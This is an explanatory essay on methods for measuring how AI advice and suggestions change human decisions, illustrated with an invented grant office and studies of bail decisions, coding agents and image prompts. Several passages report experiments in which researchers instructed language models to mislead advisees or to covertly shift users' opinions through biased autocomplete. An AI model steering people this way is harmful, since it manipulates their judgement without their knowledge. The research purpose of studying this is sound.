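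Despite this influence, accuracy did not improve in the fifth conversation of the first experiment. It was 51% beforehand and 47% afterwards, roughly what the design would produce if people simply deferred. The adviser always disagreed and was right about half the time, so someone who always gave way would lose about as many correct answers as they gained.

A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions. All the decision-makers received feedback. Over all five conversations, they ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a person. In the fifth conversation, the helpful GPT-5 adviser persuaded 90% of the people it advised, and the mixed one persuaded 55%. Helpful human advisers persuaded 51% and mixed ones 45%, a difference that chance could explain. The human advisers often knew little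 about the question they had to argue, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the adviser being human. Assignment was also not fully random, because people who found no human partner within three minutes got GPT-5 instead. Leaving them out did not change the main results.

None of these advisers was neutral, since even the helpful one had instructions to persuade, which an ordinary assistant doesn't have. The experiments show how far people will follow a model told to mislead them, but not how often an ordinary assistant would mislead them.

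### Consent and debriefing

These experiments deliberately push people towards choices that may be worse for them, and describing the push in advance could spoil the measurement. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study required some deception, and promised a full explanation afterwards. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. Such people may be less trusting than the average shopper, or less bothered by being deceived. Warning participants may affect the results less than experimenters fear. More than half of the shoppers who had a warning and labels still chose a sponsored book, although the comparison with unwarned shoppers spans two months of recruitment.

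The grant office has a harder problem, because an officer can't consent on behalf of applicants. If the foundation used the unfavourable prompt on 300 live applications from young organisations, about nine would lose grants they would have received under the neutral prompt. The foundation should instead use applications it has already decided, even if officers take these less seriously. It should do the same when testing less obvious kinds of steering, such as biased autocomplete.

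A debriefing should say outright that the experimenter told the model to steer people. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants with an unhelpful adviser knew it was often wrong, but thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. Afterwards the researchers told them about the instruction and gave them the correct answer to every question. Factual errors are easier to correct this way than judgements about a book or an applicant, which have no answer key.

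Telling people about the steering may not undo it. Salvi and colleagues let participants choose between keeping their book and taking $1, then offered the choice again after revealing which books had sponsors. About a third kept the book at first, and most of them kept it again after the disclosure. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group.

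This does not settle whether the persuasion persisted. Some people may have come to like a book for good reasons, and their only alternative was a dollar. A better test would let participants choose again from the whole catalogue and see whether the share choosing sponsored books fell from 61% to the 27% seen with the neutral chatbot.

The invented foundation could run such a test on its old applications. After the debriefing, officers who had seen favourable summaries of young organisations would receive neutral summaries of the same files and decide again. If they then funded 44%, while officers who saw neutral summaries both times funded 40%, 4 of the original 6 points would have remained after the debriefing.

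## Hiding or altering the suggestions

In a suggestion ablation, the experimenter hides, delays or replaces a model's suggestion to see what people decide without it. This is a narrower change than editing the system prompt, which can alter everything the model writes. In the invented grant office, model A would still read all 1,000 applications, but officers would see its ratings for only a random half of them.

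### Silent deployment

For the other half, the foundation uses silent deployment, which means it runs the model and records its rating without showing it to the officer. Wang and Baiocchi note that this lets the analyst observe the recommendation in every case, whether or not the decision-maker saw it. Because every file has a recorded rating, the foundation can compare how often officers agree with the model when they see its rating and when they don't, as well as how many applications they fund. An ordinary no-model arm would allow only the second comparison.

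The software should produce the hidden rating when the officer opens the file. If the foundation ran the model months later, chance variation or an unannounced update could produce a different rating from the one the officer would have seen.

The foundation also has to decide which part of the model's output to hide, because Model A writes a summary as well as a rating. An officer who reads a lukewarm summary can guess that the rating is low, so hiding only the rating might change very little. Doing so measures what the rating adds to the summary. The foundation has to hide both to measure their combined effect.

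Hiding is one of several ways to alter a suggestion:

| Change | What happens in the invented grant office | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | The officer never sees the rating | Whether seeing it changes decisions |
| Delay | The officer records her own decision, then sees the rating and may revise | Which decisions she revises |
| Replace | The officer sees a 4 where the model gave a 2 | Whether she follows the number whatever the file contains |
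| Show as static text | The officer reads the model's arguments in a list instead of receiving them as she writes | What the interactive delivery adds to the arguments |

As with the slanted prompts, the foundation should replace ratings only on applications it has already decided.

Silent deployment works best when the model gives one suggestion per case, because the software cannot record what a hidden conversation would have contained.

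### Yielding and contrarian decisions

Wang and Baiocchi sort decisions into four kinds, according to whether each would match the recommendation with the recommendation hidden and with it shown. The examples in the table are invented, and the model recommends rejection in all of them.

| Kind of decision | Rating hidden | Rating shown | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | Agrees | Agrees | The officer rejects the application either way |
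| Never aligned | Disagrees | Disagrees | She funds it either way |
| Yielding | Disagrees | Agrees | She would have funded it, but rejects it after seeing the rating |
| Contrarian | Agrees | Disagrees | She would have rejected it, but funds it after seeing the rating |

The rating changes the decision only in the yielding and contrarian cases. A contrarian decision can be sensible, as in the earlier example where a suspiciously generous rating made an officer reread the budget.

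Suppose that officers agree with the model when they fund an application it rates 4 or 5 or reject one it rates lower. They agree with the hidden rating on 60% of files and with the shown rating on 78%. The 60% consists of always aligned and contrarian decisions, and the 78% consists of always aligned and yielding decisions. Subtracting one from the other removes the always aligned decisions:

(always aligned + yielding) − (always aligned + contrarian) = 78% − 60%

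yielding − contrarian = 18 percentage points

The two agreement rates are consistent with any share of yielding decisions from 18% to 40%. The share is 18% if no decisions are contrarian, and 28% if 10% are. It cannot exceed 40%, because officers can yield only on files where they would otherwise have disagreed with the model. At that limit, 22% of decisions would be contrarian and the remaining 38% always aligned.

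Officers would have agreed with the model anyway on somewhere between 38% and 60% of all files, so the 78% agreement rate does not measure the model's influence.

Wang and Baiocchi assume that no decisions are contrarian, which lets them estimate whether yielding leads to better outcomes:

effect per yielding decision = (average outcome when shown − average outcome when hidden) ÷ (agreement when shown − agreement when hidden)

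Suppose an expert panel approves of 70% of decisions made with the rating hidden and 73% of those made with it shown. Dividing this 3-point gain by the 18% of decisions in which the officer yields gives a gain of about 17 percentage points per yielding decision. There are only two possible decisions, and an officer who yields switches from one to the other, so exactly one of them is right. A 17-point gain therefore means that the panel sided with the model on about 58% of these files and with the officer's original view on 42%.

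The silent record provides a benchmark for the 58%. If the panel sided with the model in half of the files where officers disagreed with a hidden rating, officers who yielded at random would gain nothing. A figure of 58% would then suggest that officers were slightly better than chance at recognising good advice. With only 500 files in each arm, though, chance could easily produce the whole 3-point difference.

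If some decisions are contrarian, the calculation mixes their effects with those of yielding. The foundation can look for contrarian decisions by comparing agreement with hidden and shown suggestions within each kind of file. If officers agree with 70% of the 5s hidden from them but only 60% of the 5s they are shown, at least a tenth of those decisions are contrarian, apart from chance variation. Even if showing the suggestions raises agreement for every kind of file, some decisions could still be contrarian.

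### The pretrial trial in Dane County

The Wisconsin bail trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) is a good model for testing a recommendation in the field. The researchers randomised cases rather than judges. A court clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and prosecutors could not influence the number. Court employees calculated risk scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only for even-numbered cases. The odd-numbered cases were therefore a silent deployment, except that court employees using a formula produced the scores instead of a language model.

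The printout scored the risk that an arrestee would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It also gave an overall recommendation and listed the criminal history and age used to calculate the scores. The trial measures the effect of the whole printout. A judge might respond to the history instead of the recommendation, and separating the two effects would require another arm in which judges saw only the history.

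The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests, and the judge had no printout in 943 of them. The printout barely changed how often the judge required cash bail, but it raised agreement with the recommendation from 69.9% to 75.5%. The share of yielding decisions was therefore 5.6 percentage points higher than the share of contrarian ones, but the yielding share itself could be anywhere from 5.6% to about 30%.

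Imai and colleagues also found what they call suggestive evidence that the printout affected men and women differently. In totals calculated from their published counts, the judge released 79% of women without the printout and 84% with it, while the rate for men fell from 74% to 72%. Only 400 of the arrestees were women, and chance could explain these raw differences.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the recommendation, and the recommendation alone. No arrestee's bail depended on the recommendation alone, so they had to work out how it would have performed.

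They could do this because they had a recommendation for every case. Where the judge and the formula agreed, both were right or both were wrong, so those cases do not affect the difference in their error rates. In 195 of the 943 cases without a printout, the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the researchers could see how that person behaved after release. In the other 89 disagreements, the judge required cash bail and the formula recommended release, and the researchers could not tell which was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range for the difference in error rates, using the assumptions most and least favourable to the formula. The cases with a printout helped to narrow the range, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average.

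The formula would have required cash bail in 36% of the cases without a printout, compared with 25% for the judge. More of its cash bail decisions would have been unnecessary, especially for non-white arrestees. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favoured the judge only if one considers unnecessary cash bail at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35.

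The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model, for recommendations on the same cases. It too would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3 had only the information used by the formula, while the judge also had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. Experimenters can use old cases in this way to evaluate a new model working alone, but the test does not show how the judge would have responded to Llama 3's recommendations, because the judge never saw them.

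Records like these can also help an organisation decide when to show a suggestion. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the best simple rule was to show the recommendation only when an arrestee had both a fairly high risk score and a warning for violence. Compared with never showing it, this rule would have reduced the error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

These are interim results from one county, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. But they fit the conclusion of *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A language model that argues for its recommendation might have a larger effect than a printed score.

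### Biased autocomplete

Suggestions can also influence people who never accept them. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about controversial subjects. Some had an assistant whose suggested continuations favoured one side. Dolan (2026) gives the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, a news report that includes an interview with Williams-Ceci.

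In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. A second group saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed questions about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose.

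On a five-point scale, people who had the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote without help. About 30% of those with the autocomplete accepted none of the suggested text, yet the shift appeared in that group too. Counting accepted suggestions would have missed the influence on them. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* also reports the shift among people who used none of the text.

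The result for this group may be biased, because people chose whether to accept suggestions. The comparison would understate the shift if opponents of testing were more likely to refuse the suggestions, and overstate it if people who already favoured testing refused them because they had plenty of arguments of their own. Comparing everyone who had the autocomplete with everyone who wrote without help avoids this problem.

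The autocomplete also changed attitudes more than the list of arguments did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues take this as evidence that part of the effect comes from people working the biased views into their own writing. People who accepted no text could still have done this in their own words. But people saw the list before writing and the suggestions while writing, so the timing differed as well as the format. Keeping the list visible while people wrote would be a closer comparison. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism.

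The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could track how each person's views changed. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The opinions of people who had the assistant moved towards the model's position, but those of the control group did not.

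The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. A small reduction might have gone undetected because the 1,097 participants were spread over several groups, but the warnings did not come close to removing the effect. Most people who saw biased suggestions considered the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

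Suppose the invented foundation adds autocomplete to the form where officers explain their decisions. It would do better to switch autocomplete on or off for a whole file than to hide every second suggestion. An officer who has read one suggestion may carry its argument into the next sentence, and each suggestion depends on the text she has written so far, so hiding every second one would not give a clean comparison. If the suggested arguments might also affect her later files, it would be better to keep autocomplete either on or off for each officer throughout the experiment.

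### Hiding a suggestion from someone who is used to it

A similar problem can arise with ratings. Suppose the foundation's officers have worked with model A for a year. When a rating disappears, an officer may wonder whether the software has failed, or decide less carefully because she has come to depend on the ratings. Her decision without the rating may differ from the one she would have made if she had never used the model.

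She may also have learned to judge applications as the model does. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found, in a simulated task of diagnosing disease from images, that people can go on making a biased system's errors after losing its advice. If this happened in the grant office, hiding the rating would understate the model's total influence. Officers who had never used model A might agree with its hidden ratings on only 52% of files. Daily use of the model would then have raised agreement by 26 points, to 78%, but hiding ratings from experienced officers would show only 18 of those points.

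The experiment could instead overstate the model's influence. If a missing rating unsettles officers so much that their decisions become erratic, they may agree with the hidden ratings less often than officers who never had ratings.

Despite these objections, the 18-point result is still useful. It estimates what would happen if the ratings disappeared tomorrow, which the foundation needs to know to plan for an outage. To measure the effect of having introduced the model, the foundation would have to compare officers who have the model with a separate group who never had it. This takes many more officers, for the reasons given earlier. Perhaps because of that, some researchers still have each person work under both conditions. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, 52 of the 274 trials randomised individual decisions, and in 46 of those each person made an unpredictable mixture of assisted and unassisted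 decisions, a design that can give biased results if people adapt over time.

Another solution is to have the officer record a first judgement on every file before she sees the rating. She still sees a rating for every file, so a missing one cannot unsettle her. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* used this method. On each of 300 trials, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. They changed it on 32.7% of the trials where the system's answer differed from theirs and on 0.3% of those where it matched.

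If the first answer is what people would have decided without the system, these figures measure yielding and contrarian decisions directly. Contrarian decisions were extremely rare, which supports Wang and Baiocchi's assumption for simple tasks like this one. They may be more common with grant applications, where a surprising rating can lead an officer to recheck the budget. If officers first disagreed with model A on 40% of files and then switched to agree with it on a third of those, about 13% of all decisions would be yielding.

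A first judgement is an imperfect substitute for a decision made without the model. An officer who knows that a rating is coming may give a hasty first answer, and once she has given an answer she may be reluctant to change it. A year of using the model may also have shaped her first judgement, so this method does not remove the effect of past use.

The foundation can at least test whether recording a first judgement changes the final decision. Officers would record a judgement before seeing the rating for a random half of the files, and see the rating immediately for the other half. Suppose they end up agreeing with the model on 72% of the files with a first judgement and 78% of the others. Recording a first judgement would then have reduced agreement by 6 percentage points, and the number of times officers changed their minds after seeing the rating would probably understate how often they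 yield to the model in their normal work.

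## Telling a real change from chance, and counting the decisions changed

Suppose one officer at the invented foundation judges each application with model A, another judges it with model B, and they decide differently on 22% of files. They would also have disagreed on some files if both had used model A, so we can't attribute all of the 22% to the swap. A model can write a different summary when it runs again, and people judge the same file differently from one another and from one day to the next.

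### Chance in the model and in the people

How much a model's answers vary between runs depends on the model and the task. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) compared three runs of each model on 1,273 questions. The least consistent model gave the same answer in all three runs on 92.3% of questions, and several models never changed an answer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one language model graded 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on 71. Another model in that study gave a probability with each verdict. On one set of answers, it changed its verdict between runs only where its average probability was between 40% and 60%. Chance may therefore also matter most for borderline grant applications.

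Long tasks give chance more opportunities to change the result. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Scores varied even at a temperature of 0. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, trace this to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. As a result, the same model can give a different answer on different hardware, or when the supplier processes the request alongside different requests.

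People are inconsistent too. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) describes courses in which pathologists scored 15 tumour samples, then scored them again the next day under new labels. They estimated whether at least half of the tumour cells carried a protein that helps doctors choose a drug. In 8.6% of 4,441 repeated readings, the same pathologist gave the opposite answer on the second day. But 207 readings went from positive to negative and 171 went the other way, so the overall share of positives fell by less than 1 percentage point. Many of the samples were close to the cut-off, so pathologists would probably change their answers less often in ordinary work.

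Different people disagree more. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, had two independent committees judge the same 882 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021. The committees accepted similar numbers of papers, 206 and 195, but disagreed on 203 of the 882 (23.0%). If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. A similar experiment in 2014, which *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) re-examines, found disagreement on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). Both experiments predate ChatGPT. If grant officers were as inconsistent as these committees, a disagreement rate of 22% between users of model A and users of model B would be no evidence of a difference between the models.

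### Comparing a swap with a rerun

The foundation therefore needs to know how many outcomes change when it changes nothing. Liu and Han (2026) measured this most clearly, for coding agents, in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on tasks that involved fixing bugs in real software, and used the benchmark's tests to determine whether each attempt passed. They then repeated runs with the same model, harness and tasks, and calculated the flip rate, which is the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other.

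| Difference between the two runs | Pairs of runs | Median flip rate on 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 22 | 13% |
| Harness | 21 | 13% |
| Model | 70 | 26% |

Rerunning the tasks with nothing changed flipped the outcome of about one task in eight, as many as changing the harness did. Without the reruns, someone could easily have attributed those flips to the harness. Swapping the model flipped twice as many outcomes as a rerun, so chance does not explain all of the model-swap flips.

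The 26% depends on which models Liu and Han compared. Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least 36 of the 45 tasks in every run, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B never passed more than 15. In each of the three harnesses, the gap between their totals means that the two models had different outcomes on at least 22 tasks. A foundation choosing between two equally capable models might see a much lower flip rate.

A harness can still have a real effect on a particular model. On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, and its scores in those two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A result from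 one model and one set of tasks may therefore not apply to another.

The number of tasks limits how small a difference such a comparison can detect. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks they would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and that no difference, however large, would give them an 80% chance. With 445 tasks, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

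A single run can be misleading, even on a large set of tasks. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

No human makes a decision in this study, so its percentages don't measure how often officers' decisions would change. An officer might ignore most differences between two summaries, or react strongly to a single word. But the foundation can use the same design with officers' decisions. It can measure how often two officers decide differently when both have model A, and compare this with how often they decide differently when one has model A and the other has model B.

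Reruns can also show that an effect is far too large to be due to chance. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested how short additions to a prompt, such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group, changed models' answers to moral dilemmas and similar questions. The additions changed how often models chose an option by 12 to 18 points on average, depending on the set of questions. Rerunning the original prompts changed it by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

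### Equal averages can hide changed decisions

In the simpler experiment, the foundation randomly assigns each file to one officer with one model. If officers fund 40% of applications with model A and 40% with model B, the average effect of the swap is zero, but many individual decisions may still have changed, as in the heart-transplant example.

This paragraph ignores chance and assumes that officers using a given model would always make the same decision on a given file. They might fund the same 400 of the 1,000 applications with either model, in which case the swap changes no decisions. Or the 400 they would fund with A and the 400 they would fund with B might not overlap at all, in which case the swap changes 800 decisions. The two 40% rates are consistent with both cases and with everything in between.

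In general, if officers fund a share p1 of applications with model A and p0 with model B, the limits are:

smallest share changed = |p1 − p0|

largest share changed = min(p1 + p0, 2 − p1 − p0)

The share of decisions that differ is smallest when every change goes in the same direction, and largest when the two sets of funded applications overlap as little as possible. If officers fund 70% with each model, they reject only 30% with each, so the two sets must overlap and at most 30% + 30% = 60% of decisions can differ.

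*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) gives the corresponding limits for the share of people a treatment harms. In the 40% example, between 0% and 40% of applicants would lose a grant because of the swap. The funding rate stays the same, so the same share would gain one, and between 0% and 80% of decisions would change in total.

Adding more files makes the two funding rates more precise but does not bring these limits closer together, because the experiment still records only one of the two possible decisions for each file. Random assignment shows how common each decision is, but not which decisions belong to the same file. The yielding decisions in the previous section were hard to count for the same reason.

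Information about the applications can narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows how to calculate the limits separately for each kind of case and then average them. Suppose half of the invented applications come from applicants with a strong record. With either model, the funding rate is 70% for these and 10% for the others, so the overall rate is still 40%. The swap can change at most 60% of decisions in the stronger half and 20% in the weaker half, so the overall maximum falls from 80% to 40%.

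The minimum can also rise when funding rates are compared within each type of project. If officers fund 50% of health projects with model A and 30% with model B, and the reverse for an equal number of education projects, the overall rate is 40% with either model, but the swap must have changed at least 20% of decisions.

In the 2021 conference experiment, one committee accepted 23.4% of papers and the other 22.1%. With those rates, they could have disagreed on anywhere from 1% to 45% of papers. The organisers found the true figure of 23% only because both committees judged every paper.

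Models with similar scores can also differ on many individual cases. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Even the highest-scoring models, all above 60%, disagreed with one another on 16% to 38% of questions. Yang and Wang rule out random noise because the models ran with fixed prompts and settings meant to remove randomness. Those settings do not remove it completely, but the results on the medical questions above suggest that chance would explain only a small part of the disagreement.

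These differences can matter even when overall accuracy is similar. Yang and Wang had eight models regrade children's essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 when people graded the essays.

### What a second judgement adds

The limits so far ignore chance in the officers' decisions. The foundation can separate that chance from the effect of the swap by having two officers judge each file. It randomly divides the files into three sets. Both officers have model A in the first set and model B in the second, while in the third, one officer has each model. Suppose officers disagree on 15% of files with the same model and on 22% with different models.

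Take a single file. Let a be the probability that a randomly chosen officer would fund it with model A, and b the probability with model B. Two officers disagree when one funds the application and the other rejects it, which happens with these probabilities:

- Both have model A: 2a(1 − a)
- Both have model B: 2b(1 − b)
- One has each model: a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

The average of the two same-model probabilities is a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). Subtracting this from the probability for different models gives the excess disagreement:

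a + b − 2ab − (a − a² + b − b²) = a² − 2ab + b² = (a − b)²

The excess for each file is the square of the change in its chance of being funded. Averaged over all files, it is 0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07. The square root of 0.07 is about 0.26, so the swap typically moves a file's chance of being funded by about 26 percentage points. The overall rate can stay at 40% if some chances rise while others fall.

"Typically" here means the root mean square, which gives more weight to large changes. An excess of 7 points could arise if every file's chance of funding moved by 26 points, or if 7% of files moved all the way between certain rejection and certain funding while the rest did not move. The ordinary average of the changes, ignoring their direction, is therefore between 7 and 26 points.

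The 7-point excess is only the minimum share of decisions that the swap changed. If the swap raised the chance of funding from 30% to 50% for every file, at least 20% of decisions would have changed, but the excess disagreement would be only 0.2² = 0.04, or 4 points.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same algebra to separate two kinds of noise in tests of language models, the variation in a model's answers to the same question and the variation from the choice of questions. Wang can measure the first by running a model again. An officer asked twice would remember the file, so the foundation uses two officers instead. The 15% therefore includes lasting differences between officers as well as day-to-day inconsistency.

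The calculation assumes that the two officers judge the same file independently. They must not discuss it, and the foundation must assign them at random. Each officer also needs a separate run of the model. If two officers with model A read the same summary, an unusually negative one could lead both to reject the application. They would then agree more often than two officers with separate summaries, making the disagreement under the same model too low and the excess too high.

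The foundation also has to average the disagreement rates for the two models. Suppose officers disagree on 20% of files when both have A and on 10% when both have B. Subtracting only the rate for A would give an excess of 2 points, and subtracting only the rate for B would give 12. Subtracting the average, 15%, still gives the correct excess of 7 points.

With 1,000 files divided equally among the three sets, the margin of error on the excess would be about 5 points either way. The typical change in an application's chance of funding could then be anywhere from about 13 to 35 points. If each officer judged many files, this range would be wider because of the grouping discussed earlier.

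### Testing the decisions that differ

The foundation may also want to know whether one model leads officers to fund *more* applications. If it has a decision with each model on every file, it can use a paired test, which compares the two decisions file by file. Suppose it has two officers judge each of the 1,000 applications, one with each model, and gets this invented result:

| | Funded with B | Rejected with B |
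|---|---|---|
| Funded with A | 310 | 90 |
| Rejected with A | 130 | 470 |

Officers fund 400 of 1,000 applications with model A and 440 with model B, a difference of 4 percentage points. The 310 applications funded with both models and the 470 rejected with both don't affect this difference. It comes entirely from the other 220 applications, of which 130 are funded only with B and 90 only with A.

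If neither model led to more funding, each of those 220 files would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. A test published by the statistician McNemar in 1947 measures how far the split departs from this:

(130 − 90)² / (130 + 90) = 1,600 / 220 = 7.3

A value this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. A test that treated the decisions as coming from two separate sets of 1,000 applications would not have detected the difference (p = 0.07), because it allows for one model having received better applications. That can't happen when both models receive the same ones.

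Files with the same decision under both models don't affect the test result. If the foundation added 10,000 hopeless applications that every officer rejected, the difference in funding rates would shrink from 4 points to less than 0.4, but the test result would be exactly the same. For this reason, Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out cases that are unlikely to flip when the aim is to detect whether a model has got worse. This would save officers' time, but the foundation could no longer report the flip rate among the remaining files as the rate for all applications.

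The coin-toss comparison also explains why Liu and Han could detect so little with 45 tasks. Two of their runs typically differed on about six tasks. If all six favoured the same harness, the probability of that happening by chance, in either direction, would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, just below the usual 5% threshold. If only five tasks differed, the probability would be about 6%, so the result would not be significant even if all five favoured the same harness.

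McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between the two directions. If 110 files favoured A and 110 favoured B, the test statistic would be zero, even though the swap might have changed many decisions. In the conference experiment, the first committee alone accepted 107 papers and the second alone accepted 96. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance nearly half the time, so it is no evidence that either committee was more generous, even though they disagreed on 203 papers. To find out whether a swap changes *which* applications get funded, the foundation has to compare the swap's flip rate with the flip rate of a rerun.

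Repeating runs makes a paired comparison more sensitive. In an example from Wang, two models answer 164 programming problems and each gets about half of them right. Their scores would have to differ by about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, and by about 8 points in a paired one. If each model answered every problem many times and the researcher averaged the results, a difference of 2 to 4 points would be enough in the paired test.

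Small differences can still take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point improvement on 500 coding tasks takes about 9 runs, while detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36, four times as many.

Repetition also does not show whether the same difference would appear on another set of cases, because it reduces only the chance variation in the answers. If model B happened to suit this year's applications, the foundation could run it on them 100 times and still not know what to expect next year.

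The foundation can easily run a model ten times on every file, but getting ten officers' opinions on every file would take a lot of work. It could first run both models repeatedly and find the files on which their ratings differ by more than each model's own ratings vary between runs. It could then ask for extra officers' opinions mainly on those files, and on a random sample of the rest in case officers respond to differences in the summaries that the ratings don't reflect.

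## Dividing the effect between the model and its users

When the invented foundation swaps model A for model B, its officers change their behaviour too. They may word their requests differently, check the summaries more or less carefully, and stop asking questions earlier or later. The measured effect of the swap includes these changes, so the foundation has to separate them from the model's direct effect if it is choosing between paying for a better model and training its officers.

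Users' response to a better model can outweigh the improvement in the model. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each, gave a random subset algorithmic recommendations, and randomly varied the quality of those recommendations. Recruiters with better recommendations judged applications less accurately than recruiters with worse ones. Dell'Acqua also recorded what recruiters looked up and how long they took. Those with better recommendations spent less time and effort, and were more likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically. This suggests that they lost more accuracy by checking less than they gained from the better recommendations.

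### Replaying old prompts on a new model

An experiment with image generators shows how to measure one of these responses, the change in what people ask for. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked people to reproduce a target image by writing prompts, which are text descriptions that the generator turns into pictures. They ran the experiment in December 2023 and analysed 1,893 participants. Each had one of three systems, chosen at random, and did not know which:

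- DALL-E 2, an older image generator from OpenAI
- DALL-E 3, its successor, with a hidden instruction to use the participant's prompt as written
- DALL-E 3 with its default behaviour, in which GPT-4 rewrites each prompt before the generator receives it

Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts at recreating one of 15 images. They could see their earlier prompts and pictures, but the generator processed each prompt independently. They earned $4, and the best fifth received another $8. For each prompt, the researchers generated ten pictures, used another AI model to score how closely each resembled the target, and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance.

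People using DALL-E 3 with their prompts as written scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and they more often refined an earlier prompt instead of starting again. The difference in length grew with each attempt, as one would expect if people were responding to the pictures they got back.

To find out how much these changes in prompting mattered, Jahani and colleagues used replay, which means feeding inputs written for one model to another. Several weeks after the experiment, they ran the prompts from the first two groups through both generators. They included the generator each prompt was written for so that any update by OpenAI in the meantime would affect both sides of the comparison.

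Let Q(model, prompts) be the average score for a given model and set of prompts. The total gain then has two parts:

Q(new, new) − Q(old, old) = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing only the model, and the second is the effect of changing only the prompts. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher when run on DALL-E 3, which is 51% of the total gain. The other 49% came from the different prompts people wrote when they had DALL-E 3.

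The estimate of the model's part is more precise because it compares the same prompts on both generators, while the estimate of the prompts' part compares different people. The prompts' part is estimated at 0.0079, and its p-value of 0.024 implies a margin of error of about 0.007. If the model's part is exactly 0.0084, the prompts could account for between about a tenth and nearly two-thirds of the gain.

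Automatic rewriting did not replace people's own adaptation. Participants whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote by default scored only 0.0069 higher than DALL-E 2 users, so the rewriting erased 58% of the gain (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. It also altered 59% of the prompts in the group where it was told to leave them alone, though less heavily. The experiment therefore compared light rewriting with heavy rewriting, and the loss might have been larger if GPT-4 had left the second group's prompts unchanged.

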